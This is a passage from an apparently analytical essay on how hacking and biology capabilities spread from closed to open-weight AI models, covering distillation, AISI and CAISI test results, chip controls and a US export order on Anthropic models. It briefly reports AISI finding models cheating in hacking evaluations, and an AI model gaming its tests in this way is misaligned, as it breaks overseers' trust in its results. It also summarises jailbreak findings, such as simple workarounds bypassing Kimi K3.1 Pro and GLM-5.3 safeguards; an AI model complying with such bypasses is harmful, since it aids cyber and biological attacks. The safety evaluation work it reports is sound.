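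Anthropic concludes that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models. If so, DeepSeek's success was weaker evidence than it seemed that export controls on chips had failed, because some of the ability came from American models trained on chips that China couldn't buy. QOSHE's *China's AI Heist* (2026), which first appeared in Foreign Affairs, also makes a complaint about fairness. Every major American provider forbids customers to train competing systems on its outputs. American companies follow these terms, so they can't use the method that helped Chinese companies build the best open-weight models.

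Graylin finds the charge hard to reconcile with the strength of Chinese research. Researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. He also says that most or all laboratories, including American ones, distill one another's models. Chinese laboratories are just easier to catch, because they have to use American companies' servers, whereas nobody can see what an American company does with a Chinese model it has downloaded.

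Neither side's figures do much to settle how far Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. Anthropic's counts show that copying took place but not how much it improved any model, and 150,000 exchanges seems too few to explain much of DeepSeek's ability. Graylin's figures show that China has plenty of able researchers, but some of them work for American companies, and able researchers can distill too. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, looks at particular advances instead. Although he supports sanctions against laboratories that commit fraud on an industrial scale, he writes that DeepSeek's R1 owed its efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot itself developed its technique for running swarms of AI agents. He expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

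Events in November partly tested that forecast. Citing Reuters, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot said that this had slowed the company down, and that it had started distilling Google's and Meta's latest models instead. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and one source partly blamed the same safeguards. These are anonymous accounts about two companies, but they best fit Fedasiuk's view, because they suggest that losing some distillation set the companies back and that Moonshot could still turn to other models.

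The answer affects how far anyone can control the spread. The more Chinese models rely on distillation, the more the lag depends on how well American companies protect their services. If they rely on it little, even perfect protection would lengthen the lag only slightly.

### Several channels at once

Moonshot's switch to other teachers shows why it is hard to stop a capability from spreading by closing one channel. A follower gets the capability as soon as any channel works, so it waits only as long as the fastest channel takes.

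Commey (2026) models this with simple mathematics in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Suppose each channel has a constant rate of success, so that the chance of success in the coming month doesn't depend on how long the follower has already waited. A channel with a rate of λ per year then takes 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it still hasn't worked after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the channels are independent, the chance that none has worked is the product of these terms. Multiplying them adds the exponents, so the combined rate is the sum of the channels' rates.

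Take a follower with three channels and some invented rates. Distillation has a rate of 1.2 a year, which means an average wait of 10 months. The follower's own research has a rate of 0.8, or 15 months, and theft has a rate of 0.4, or 30 months. The chance that the follower is still waiting after *t* years is

e^(−1.2*t*) × e^(−0.8*t*) × e^(−0.4*t*) = e^(−2.4*t*)

and the average wait is 1/2.4 years, or 5 months. That is half as long as the fastest channel would take alone.

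| What the leader closes | Combined rate per year | Average wait | Chance that the follower succeeds within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | 5 months | 91% |
| Theft | 2.0 | 6 months | 86% |
| Half of distillation | 1.8 | 6.7 months | 83% |
| All distillation | 1.2 | 10 months | 70% |

If the leader makes theft impossible, which would be very difficult, it adds one month to its lead. Ending distillation completely adds five months, but less than two if the follower finds other models to distill from that are half as useful.

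The same arithmetic applies to the number of followers, because only one needs to publish its weights for everyone to have the capability. If six laboratories would each need three years on average, their combined rate is two successes a year, so the first would succeed after about six months.

In real channels, very short waits are less likely than the formula implies, because nobody can distill a model before they can query it, and training takes time. Commey's baseline uses an average of about 1.05 years for a well-equipped adversary, but that value was chosen for the model, not measured.

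The assumption that the channels are independent matters more. Commey's model leaves out common shocks, which are events that slow several channels at once. A chip shortage would be one, because a follower needs chips for its own research, for training on a teacher model's answers and for running a stolen model. Constantin reports that Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models, and that losing all of it could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Restricting something that most channels need is therefore a better way to slow the spread than closing the channels one at a time.

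### The falling price of a fixed capability

Even if the number of people with access to a capability stayed the same, they could use it more and more cheaply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

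The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. The table shows how the cost of a job falls from $100 when it first becomes possible, both at the average rate and if the yearly rate slows evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 75-fold to 4.7-fold.

| Time since the job became possible | Cost at a steady 13-fold a year | Cost if the fall starts fast and slows evenly |
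|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $28 | $14 |
| 12 months | $7.70 | $2.70 |
| 24 months | $0.59 | $0.28 |

Roodman and Bye warn against reading their numbers as exact. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compiled prices for 3,208 models and found a much slower decline, with the price of AI of a given quality falling by about half in a year. Zhu follows prices across the whole market, whereas Epoch AI looks for the cheapest model that is good enough, as a cost-conscious criminal would. But Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models write out so much more reasoning for each task. Breaking into a company's network takes many more steps than answering a multiple-choice question, so its price is probably falling more slowly than 13-fold a year.

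A lower price also doesn't mean that the developer has lost control of the model. Both models in the science example are closed and come from OpenAI. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies' business less than it appears, because those companies' own models are getting cheaper at each level of ability.

The price of a question also doesn't include the hardware needed to run a model privately. A commercial service spreads the cost of its chips over thousands of customers, but a group that wants no one to see its requests has to pay for every chip itself. For Kimi K3, that means the twenty or so chips mentioned earlier.

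Smaller models eventually reduce the need for expensive hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general tests. Graylin says some of Alibaba's small Qwen models run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier. If general tests are also a fair guide to dangerous skills, the need for expensive hardware keeps a new capability off home computers for about a year.

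## How far dangerous capabilities have spread

The argument from spread needs measurements of dangerous capabilities, and general tests are only a rough guide to these. On Epoch AI's index of overall ability, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry finds a longer lag for hacking alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Two government institutes and several independent testers have published some measurements of cyberattack capabilities, but the public evidence on biological weapons is thin.

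### Months behind in hacking

Testers usually measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that did as well and counting the months between the two releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023, published such a comparison in July 2026, titled *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It covered GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released in June, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI chose them because each may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

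The first test had 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight usually take more than ten years of experience. Each model got five attempts at every task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

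The second test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models at hacking.

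AISI's summary figure of a 4 to 7 month lag therefore applies to the best open model of the time. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the lag had shortened.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI didn't run the open models on their developers' own services, so actual costs may differ. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra attempts help little if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

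AISI acknowledges several limits to the study. It made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence. When a model stalls, the score doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long task. The networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a separate post that month, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, which makes any score a little less certain.

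The American counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also finds the model as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. CAISI used different tasks, so this is good corroboration. But it found GLM-5.2's overall ability equal to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the general lag six months, two months longer than the hacking lag. Epoch AI's figures show the opposite, with a longer lag in hacking than in general ability. A two-month difference between such estimates probably reflects the choice of tests as much as the models.

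All the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched had come out by February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from its July results whether open models would reproduce those jumps.

### Kimi K3 and the size of the gap

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the next strong open model, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it together. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models.

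One of the tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and scores how far the model gets toward turning each flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 24% and K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 never reached it.

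The institutes also ran The Last Ones. The table adds AISI's April results for two older models, as reported in Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | None |
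| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading American models | By July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

K3 was 11.5 steps short of the leaders, which looks like a large gap in ability. But it had slightly overtaken Opus 4.6, which was the frontier in February, so it was about five months behind. A lag of a few months can produce a large gap when the frontier is moving quickly, because the gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the frontier's speed. Between February and July the frontier rose from 16 steps to 28.5, or 2.5 steps a month. At that speed, a gap of 11.5 steps takes about four and a half months to develop.

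A follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows, and that is roughly what happened in the spring of 2026. The wider gap helps defenders only while it lasts. If the lag holds, a wide gap today means that the models attackers can download will improve sharply within a few months.

The ExploitBench results fit this picture less neatly. K3 scored 32%, while GPT-5.5, released three months before it in April, had scored 41% in a CAISI run two weeks earlier. K3 was therefore behind an older model, though not by a huge margin. A few models at the very top account for most of the gap between 32% and 76%. The comparison across runs is only rough, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier run and 24% in the later one.

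The Decoder suggests that K3 is weaker at hacking than at other tasks because of distillation. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, the training data would contain plenty of ordinary programming but little advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks those requests. That is plausible, but K3's scores would look the same if Moonshot had never tried to make it good at hacking.

The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can't get those models to do all of this, but K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The wide gap is therefore between what American companies hold and what anyone can download. The gap in what a criminal can use is narrower, and a criminal whom the closed models refuse might do better with K3.

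Even a 10% success rate can matter, because ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of at least one success. That holds in a simulation where failure has no consequences. In a company with alarms and a security team, a single failure could alert defenders and prevent further attempts. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access.

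### GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model could find and exploit security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Zhipu used the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, then published the weights.

A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos, can build a complete attack on a software flaw without human help. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but they cite an assessment by CAISI that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double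 its predecessor's, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos, an open model reproduced April's jump in four to five months. Other measurements suggest it is further behind. Barry puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. If he counts from its release in August, it matches the closed frontier of January or February, before Mythos existed. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model so far, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

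These findings can all be true, because writing an attack on a known flaw and carrying a long operation through to the end are different skills, and GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up faster in the first. The lag in hacking appears to have stayed between four and seven months through the summer of 2026, even though frontier progress had sped up.

When Mozilla repairs a flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the repaired code before the update reaches users, so attackers can study the flaw while users are still vulnerable. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use these repairs to develop a working attack with about $1,000 of compute. It did this for six recent versions of Firefox. A victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords.

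The method requires an existing fix, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can find such flaws unaided. An obvious remedy is for Mozilla to ship updates sooner. But Firefox has about 200 million users, and skilled attackers used to need time to do this work by hand.

### What open models refuse to do

Developers of open models train them to refuse harmful requests, but the refusals depend heavily on wording. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests CAISI gave it that stated a malicious purpose, and it held up fairly well against public jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which ask for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose.

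Security staff have good reasons to make the same requests as attackers, so a model trained to refuse them all would be useless for defense. Developers of closed models face the same problem, but their models still refuse more. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

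Newer open models haven't done much better. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude. Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, and said it had reduced the model's ability to hack, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored just behind Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of programming agents. Hacking draws on programming, so it is unclear how much hacking ability Moonshot removed.

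K3.1 Pro's refusals are easier to judge. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% when they used a simple workaround. These rates measure whether the model would help, but how useful its help would be also depends on its skill.

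Safeguards on closed models can be broken too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that work on almost any request in models from xAI and Google. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, but that for some kinds of request, breaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as breaking another released six months earlier. An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak for an open model, since anyone can train it to stop refusing. So CAISI treats its results on GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

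### Biology

These hacking figures don't measure how far open models have spread dangerous biological abilities, and AISI warns against inferring this from its July study. Two kinds of AI matter for biology: general models like Claude or GLM, which can explain and plan laboratory work, and biological design tools, which are specialized models that learn from genetic sequences or proteins instead of ordinary text.

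Most of the detailed public evidence on general models concerns frontier models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, finds that the best ones beat biologists with doctorates by up to 60% on open-ended questions. It also finds that people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for one sensitive kind of virus experiment when they used a frontier model rather than the internet alone (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of people succeeded with the internet alone, for example, that would mean about 54% succeeded with the model.

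There is much less evidence on open models. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91% and Mythos Preview at 93%. This suggests that open models have nearly all the textbook knowledge of closed ones, but a test can't show much of a difference when all the scores are above 90%. On a harder test of scientific reasoning, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos 83%. The Next Web reports that SaferAI puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks and found that it refused none of the sensitive ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI graded how willing and detailed the answers were but didn't check whether they were correct, so confident wrong answers counted as help.

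There are also good reasons to expect dangerous capabilities to spread differently in biology. A model can carry out a cyberattack itself, so a simulated attack tests most of what a real one would require. A biological weapon takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill that people can't get by downloading a model, so a model that writes a good plan removes only one obstacle. Distillation probably also transfers less capability in biology than in cyber.

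There may be no lag between the best biological design tools and the best open ones, because academic groups often publish these tools openly from the start. Some developers try to make this safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. For example, the training data for Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences, excludes viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms.

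GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that such filtering slows people down without stopping them. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on virus data and recovered part of the missing ability. In October 2026, AISI similarly found that filtering worked on protein models and left legitimate uses mostly intact, but that further training could undo it. Retraining one of these models took considerable skill until recently, and GovAI is concerned that AI coding agents can now supply some of it. AISI has also tested whether such agents can rebuild a published tool from limited information. If they can, keeping a tool's weights private is less useful.

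Filtering looks more promising in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained several models from scratch on text stripped of material related to biological threats. The models resisted later tampering far better than models with ordinary safety training, which fails after a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. But they had only 6.9 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many.

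This evidence doesn't show how many months open models trail closed ones in biology. There seems to be no public study, like AISI's on hacking, that compares open and closed models on the same biological tasks over time. Part of the reason is that AISI keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret so that they don't help anyone misuse a model. So it is reasonable to say that open models now hold a great deal of biological knowledge, but that nobody outside a few institutes knows how much closer this brings an untrained person to a weapon.

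### The attacks of autumn 2026

Real attacks have also increased. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, CyberScoop reported. The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. They used familiar methods, but their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. The center thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

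Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under seven a day. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

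None of the three reports shows what percentage of this is due to open models. The British one comes closest. It lists both open models and resold access to closed models among the attackers' tools, but has no breakdown between them. Japan's regulator counts breaches, and people think many of them involved AI, but the count doesn't show which model an attacker used, or whether they used one at all. A single flaw in a popular product can also produce hundreds of breach reports in a week. The FBI's warning, as reported, is about AI in general.

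Better records might not help much in identifying which models attackers use, because a company that finds an intruder in its network sees commands and files that look much the same whichever model wrote them. Public case files will also tend to overstate the share of misuse that involves closed models, because their developers can detect misuse and publish it, as Anthropic has done, while nobody monitors downloaded copies of open models.

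The rise in Britain began just after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, which suggests a link, but other things were happening at the same time. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a flood of serious flaws that became public within a few weeks. One of the best known, PHP2Shell, affected PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. According to The Next Web, the researchers who reported the PHP flaws had used OpenAI and Google models, so defenders' use of closed models also contributed to the turmoil. Once a flaw is public, attackers can exploit it with any capable model, or without a model at all.

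In one of the year's most notable incidents, only the defending side used open models. OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face in July, and Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The head of Hugging Face sees this as a sign that open models can protect people on a large scale. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as criminal groups, which can change their tactics in a week.

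The autumn's attacks show that people are using AI to attack others on a large scale, and that some of these attacks use downloaded models. They don't show that open models caused the rise in attacks, or that the rise would have been much smaller without them.

### Last year's capabilities and this year's

The dangerous hacking capabilities of 2025 are now widespread. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of late 2025 in both of AISI's tests, and GLM-5.3 is better. Anyone who can rent the hardware can run either model without supervision. The first step of the argument from spread therefore holds for these capabilities, which are enough to attack a small company with poor security or Firefox users waiting for an update.

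The capabilities of the best models of December 2026 have not spread in this way. AISI has built harder simulated networks since The Last Ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. Kimi K3 solved The Last Ones, which is much easier, once in ten attempts. If the lag of four to seven months continues, open models will reach the level of GPT-6 Astra sometime in 2027, but in early December 2026 a criminal couldn't download any model known to be close to it.

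Public tests may also understate how far ahead the leading companies are, because they mostly cover models that companies have released or are about to release. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level on its scale for hacking. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In those weeks, a comparison of public models would have used GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's best. On a test of complete attacks in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Sol succeeded 27% of the time and Astra 59%.

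A lag measured between public releases leaves out the time a model spends inside the company that built it. If a laboratory keeps a model private for two months and an open model matches it six months after release, the capability has taken eight months to reach an open model. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, so the gap between the two countries' leading laboratories could be smaller or larger than it appears from the tests. But someone who relies on downloading models has to wait through both the private period and the lag after release.

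## Whether the next capabilities can be held back

Nobody can take back GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, but the public can't yet download any model known to be close to GPT-6 Astra. The argument from spread works only if such a model becomes available to download within months, whatever governments do. Governments and developers can try to prevent this by keeping advanced chips from followers, stopping distillation, guarding weights against theft, testing models before release, or limiting who may publish or use open weights. In July 2026 Anthropic endorsed chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory testing, and said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

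### Chip controls

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make those chips or the machines that produce them. Since October 2022 the US government has used this scarcity to restrict sales to China. Chips are easier to control this way than software because a buyer can't copy them.

Amodei, who wrote Anthropic's July statement, calls this the most direct way to stop China's government from building more powerful AI than America's. Models improve fairly predictably as developers use more compute, and China can't yet make enough chips of its own, so he concludes that China can't overtake the United States without American chips. He also expects an indirect benefit against misuse, because Chinese companies with fewer chips will train weaker models, including the ones they publish. American law can't reach those companies in any other way.

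AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead so far, but that Chinese companies are finding workarounds and narrowing the gap. Nobody knows how large the lead would be without the controls. The workarounds include smuggling, which Amodei calls rampant, and renting computing power abroad, as Moonshot does. The US government has also loosened the controls by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

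Chip controls do less about misuse than about the race between states, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A criminal group needs about twenty high-end chips to run Kimi K3 and can rent them by the hour. The controls can delay such a model, but they hardly affect who can use it once it appears.

Some critics think it is a mistake to try to keep technology from rivals at all. A July 2026 essay in Lawfare, an American journal of law and national security, calls it a fallacy that doing so keeps the United States ahead. In August, Just Security, a similar journal, published a milder version of the argument, which accepts that controls may buy time but holds that they can no longer decide who leads, because developers around the world now build on one another's open models. That is a good objection to expecting a permanent lead from chip controls, but it doesn't weaken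 the case for using them to buy time.

### Better algorithms and the need for chips

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. That is less than outsiders had generally estimated, and it bears on how long chip controls can delay new capabilities. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that some of the models had taken much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), another co-founder and the company's chief science officer, wrote that better methods of building and training models have been the dominant source of growth in capabilities in recent years. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research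 on these methods, even if training runs don't grow much.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took this as really bad news for anyone hoping to slow the spread of AI by controlling or monitoring compute. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given capability by *g* every year, and that a follower has *k* times less compute than the leader used. After *t* years the need has fallen by a factor of *g*^*t*, so the follower can reach the capability once *g*^*t* = *k*, that is, after ln *k* / ln *g* years. The table uses invented rates of progress. It also assumes that the follower learns each new method at once and gets no more chips.

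| Follower's compute compared with what the leader used | Delay if the need falls 3-fold a year | Delay if it falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 12 months | 6 months |
| One tenth | 25 months | 12 months |
| One thirtieth | 37 months | 18 months |

If tighter controls halve the follower's compute, they add about seven and a half months to the delay at the slower rate of algorithmic improvement and about three and a half months at the faster one, because faster improvement makes up for the missing compute sooner.

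There are still reasons to think compute matters, though. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a laboratory needs chips to test new algorithms as well as to train the final model. Some algorithms also work much better in large training runs, so a follower with few chips would gain less from them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example in which a new design saves a factor of 1.1 in a small run and a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger.

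The assumption that followers learn new methods at once is also generous, since the leading American companies publish little about theirs. If the important advances are secret, algorithmic progress can lengthen a lead. Anthropic's statement also covers only "most Claude models", and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that it is consistent with Mythos and Fable having taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Those are the models whose hacking ability worried people most, so the most dangerous capabilities of 2026 may have needed the largest training runs.

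Kaplan's finding seems to weaken chip controls more as a way to keep others from reaching a given capability than as a way to stay ahead. A leader with ten times the compute can use the same new algorithms and remain in front. But the compute needed to train a model good enough for a criminal's purposes keeps falling.

### Distillation and theft

Chip controls also work less well if a follower can train its model on the answers of one built with someone else's chips, a practice called distillation. Amodei's second measure is therefore a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets China build much better models than its own chips would allow. AI companies can ban suspicious accounts, check who their customers are and hide their models' reasoning. Governments can punish the companies that do the distilling. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions, according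 to Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy.

The only sign so far that such measures work is the trouble that Moonshot and Zhipu reportedly had in November, and even then Moonshot could turn to other models. A company that sells access to a model can never fully control what customers do with the model's answers. Companies can also distill open models, which doesn't require an account that someone could ban. As open models improve, action against distillation will matter mostly for the newest capabilities.

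Guarding a model's weights protects it during the months when only its developer has it. Developers can limit how many employees and machines have access to the weights, and how much data leaves the building. At one megabyte a second, copying 1.5 terabytes, about the size of Kimi K3, would take 17 days, which gives a security team time to notice. Insiders and the intelligence services of large states are harder to stop.

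No theft of frontier weights from the leading American companies is publicly known. In the invented example with three channels, making theft impossible added only a month to the follower's average wait. But this figure understates the value of security against a hostile state, because stolen weights give a rival the frontier model itself, while distillation gives it a weaker copy some months later. Security also doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own weights.

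### Stopping a release by government order

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control weights directly. Its rule on the spread of AI required exporters to get a license before sending abroad the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule also covered models that foreign companies had trained on American chips (Caixin Global, 2025). Published weights were exempt because officials judged that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed the threat for the time being.

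A license works for a transfer between companies, where the government can examine the buyer, but it makes little sense for a file that anyone can download, short of banning publication. Still, exempting published weights from the license requirement left open the easiest way for capabilities to spread. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. By Kaplan's figures, the rule's threshold would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026 anyway.

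The Trump administration later used export controls on closed models itself, and far more abruptly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

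Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and their report led to the order, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. It complied with the order but warned that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. It did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear process set out in law.

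The government lifted the controls after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but the government at first cleared Mythos 5 only for American organizations. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

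So a government can take a frontier model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, without passing a new law. People who say nobody can hold back the next capabilities have to account for this. The order worked because Anthropic had kept the weights on servers it controlled. It had no effect on foreign companies, and R Street's *Model Panic* notes that GLM-5.2 came out on June 13, a day after the order. Nobody could withdraw GLM-5.2, although it was weaker at hacking than the models Anthropic had just withdrawn.

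### Tests before release

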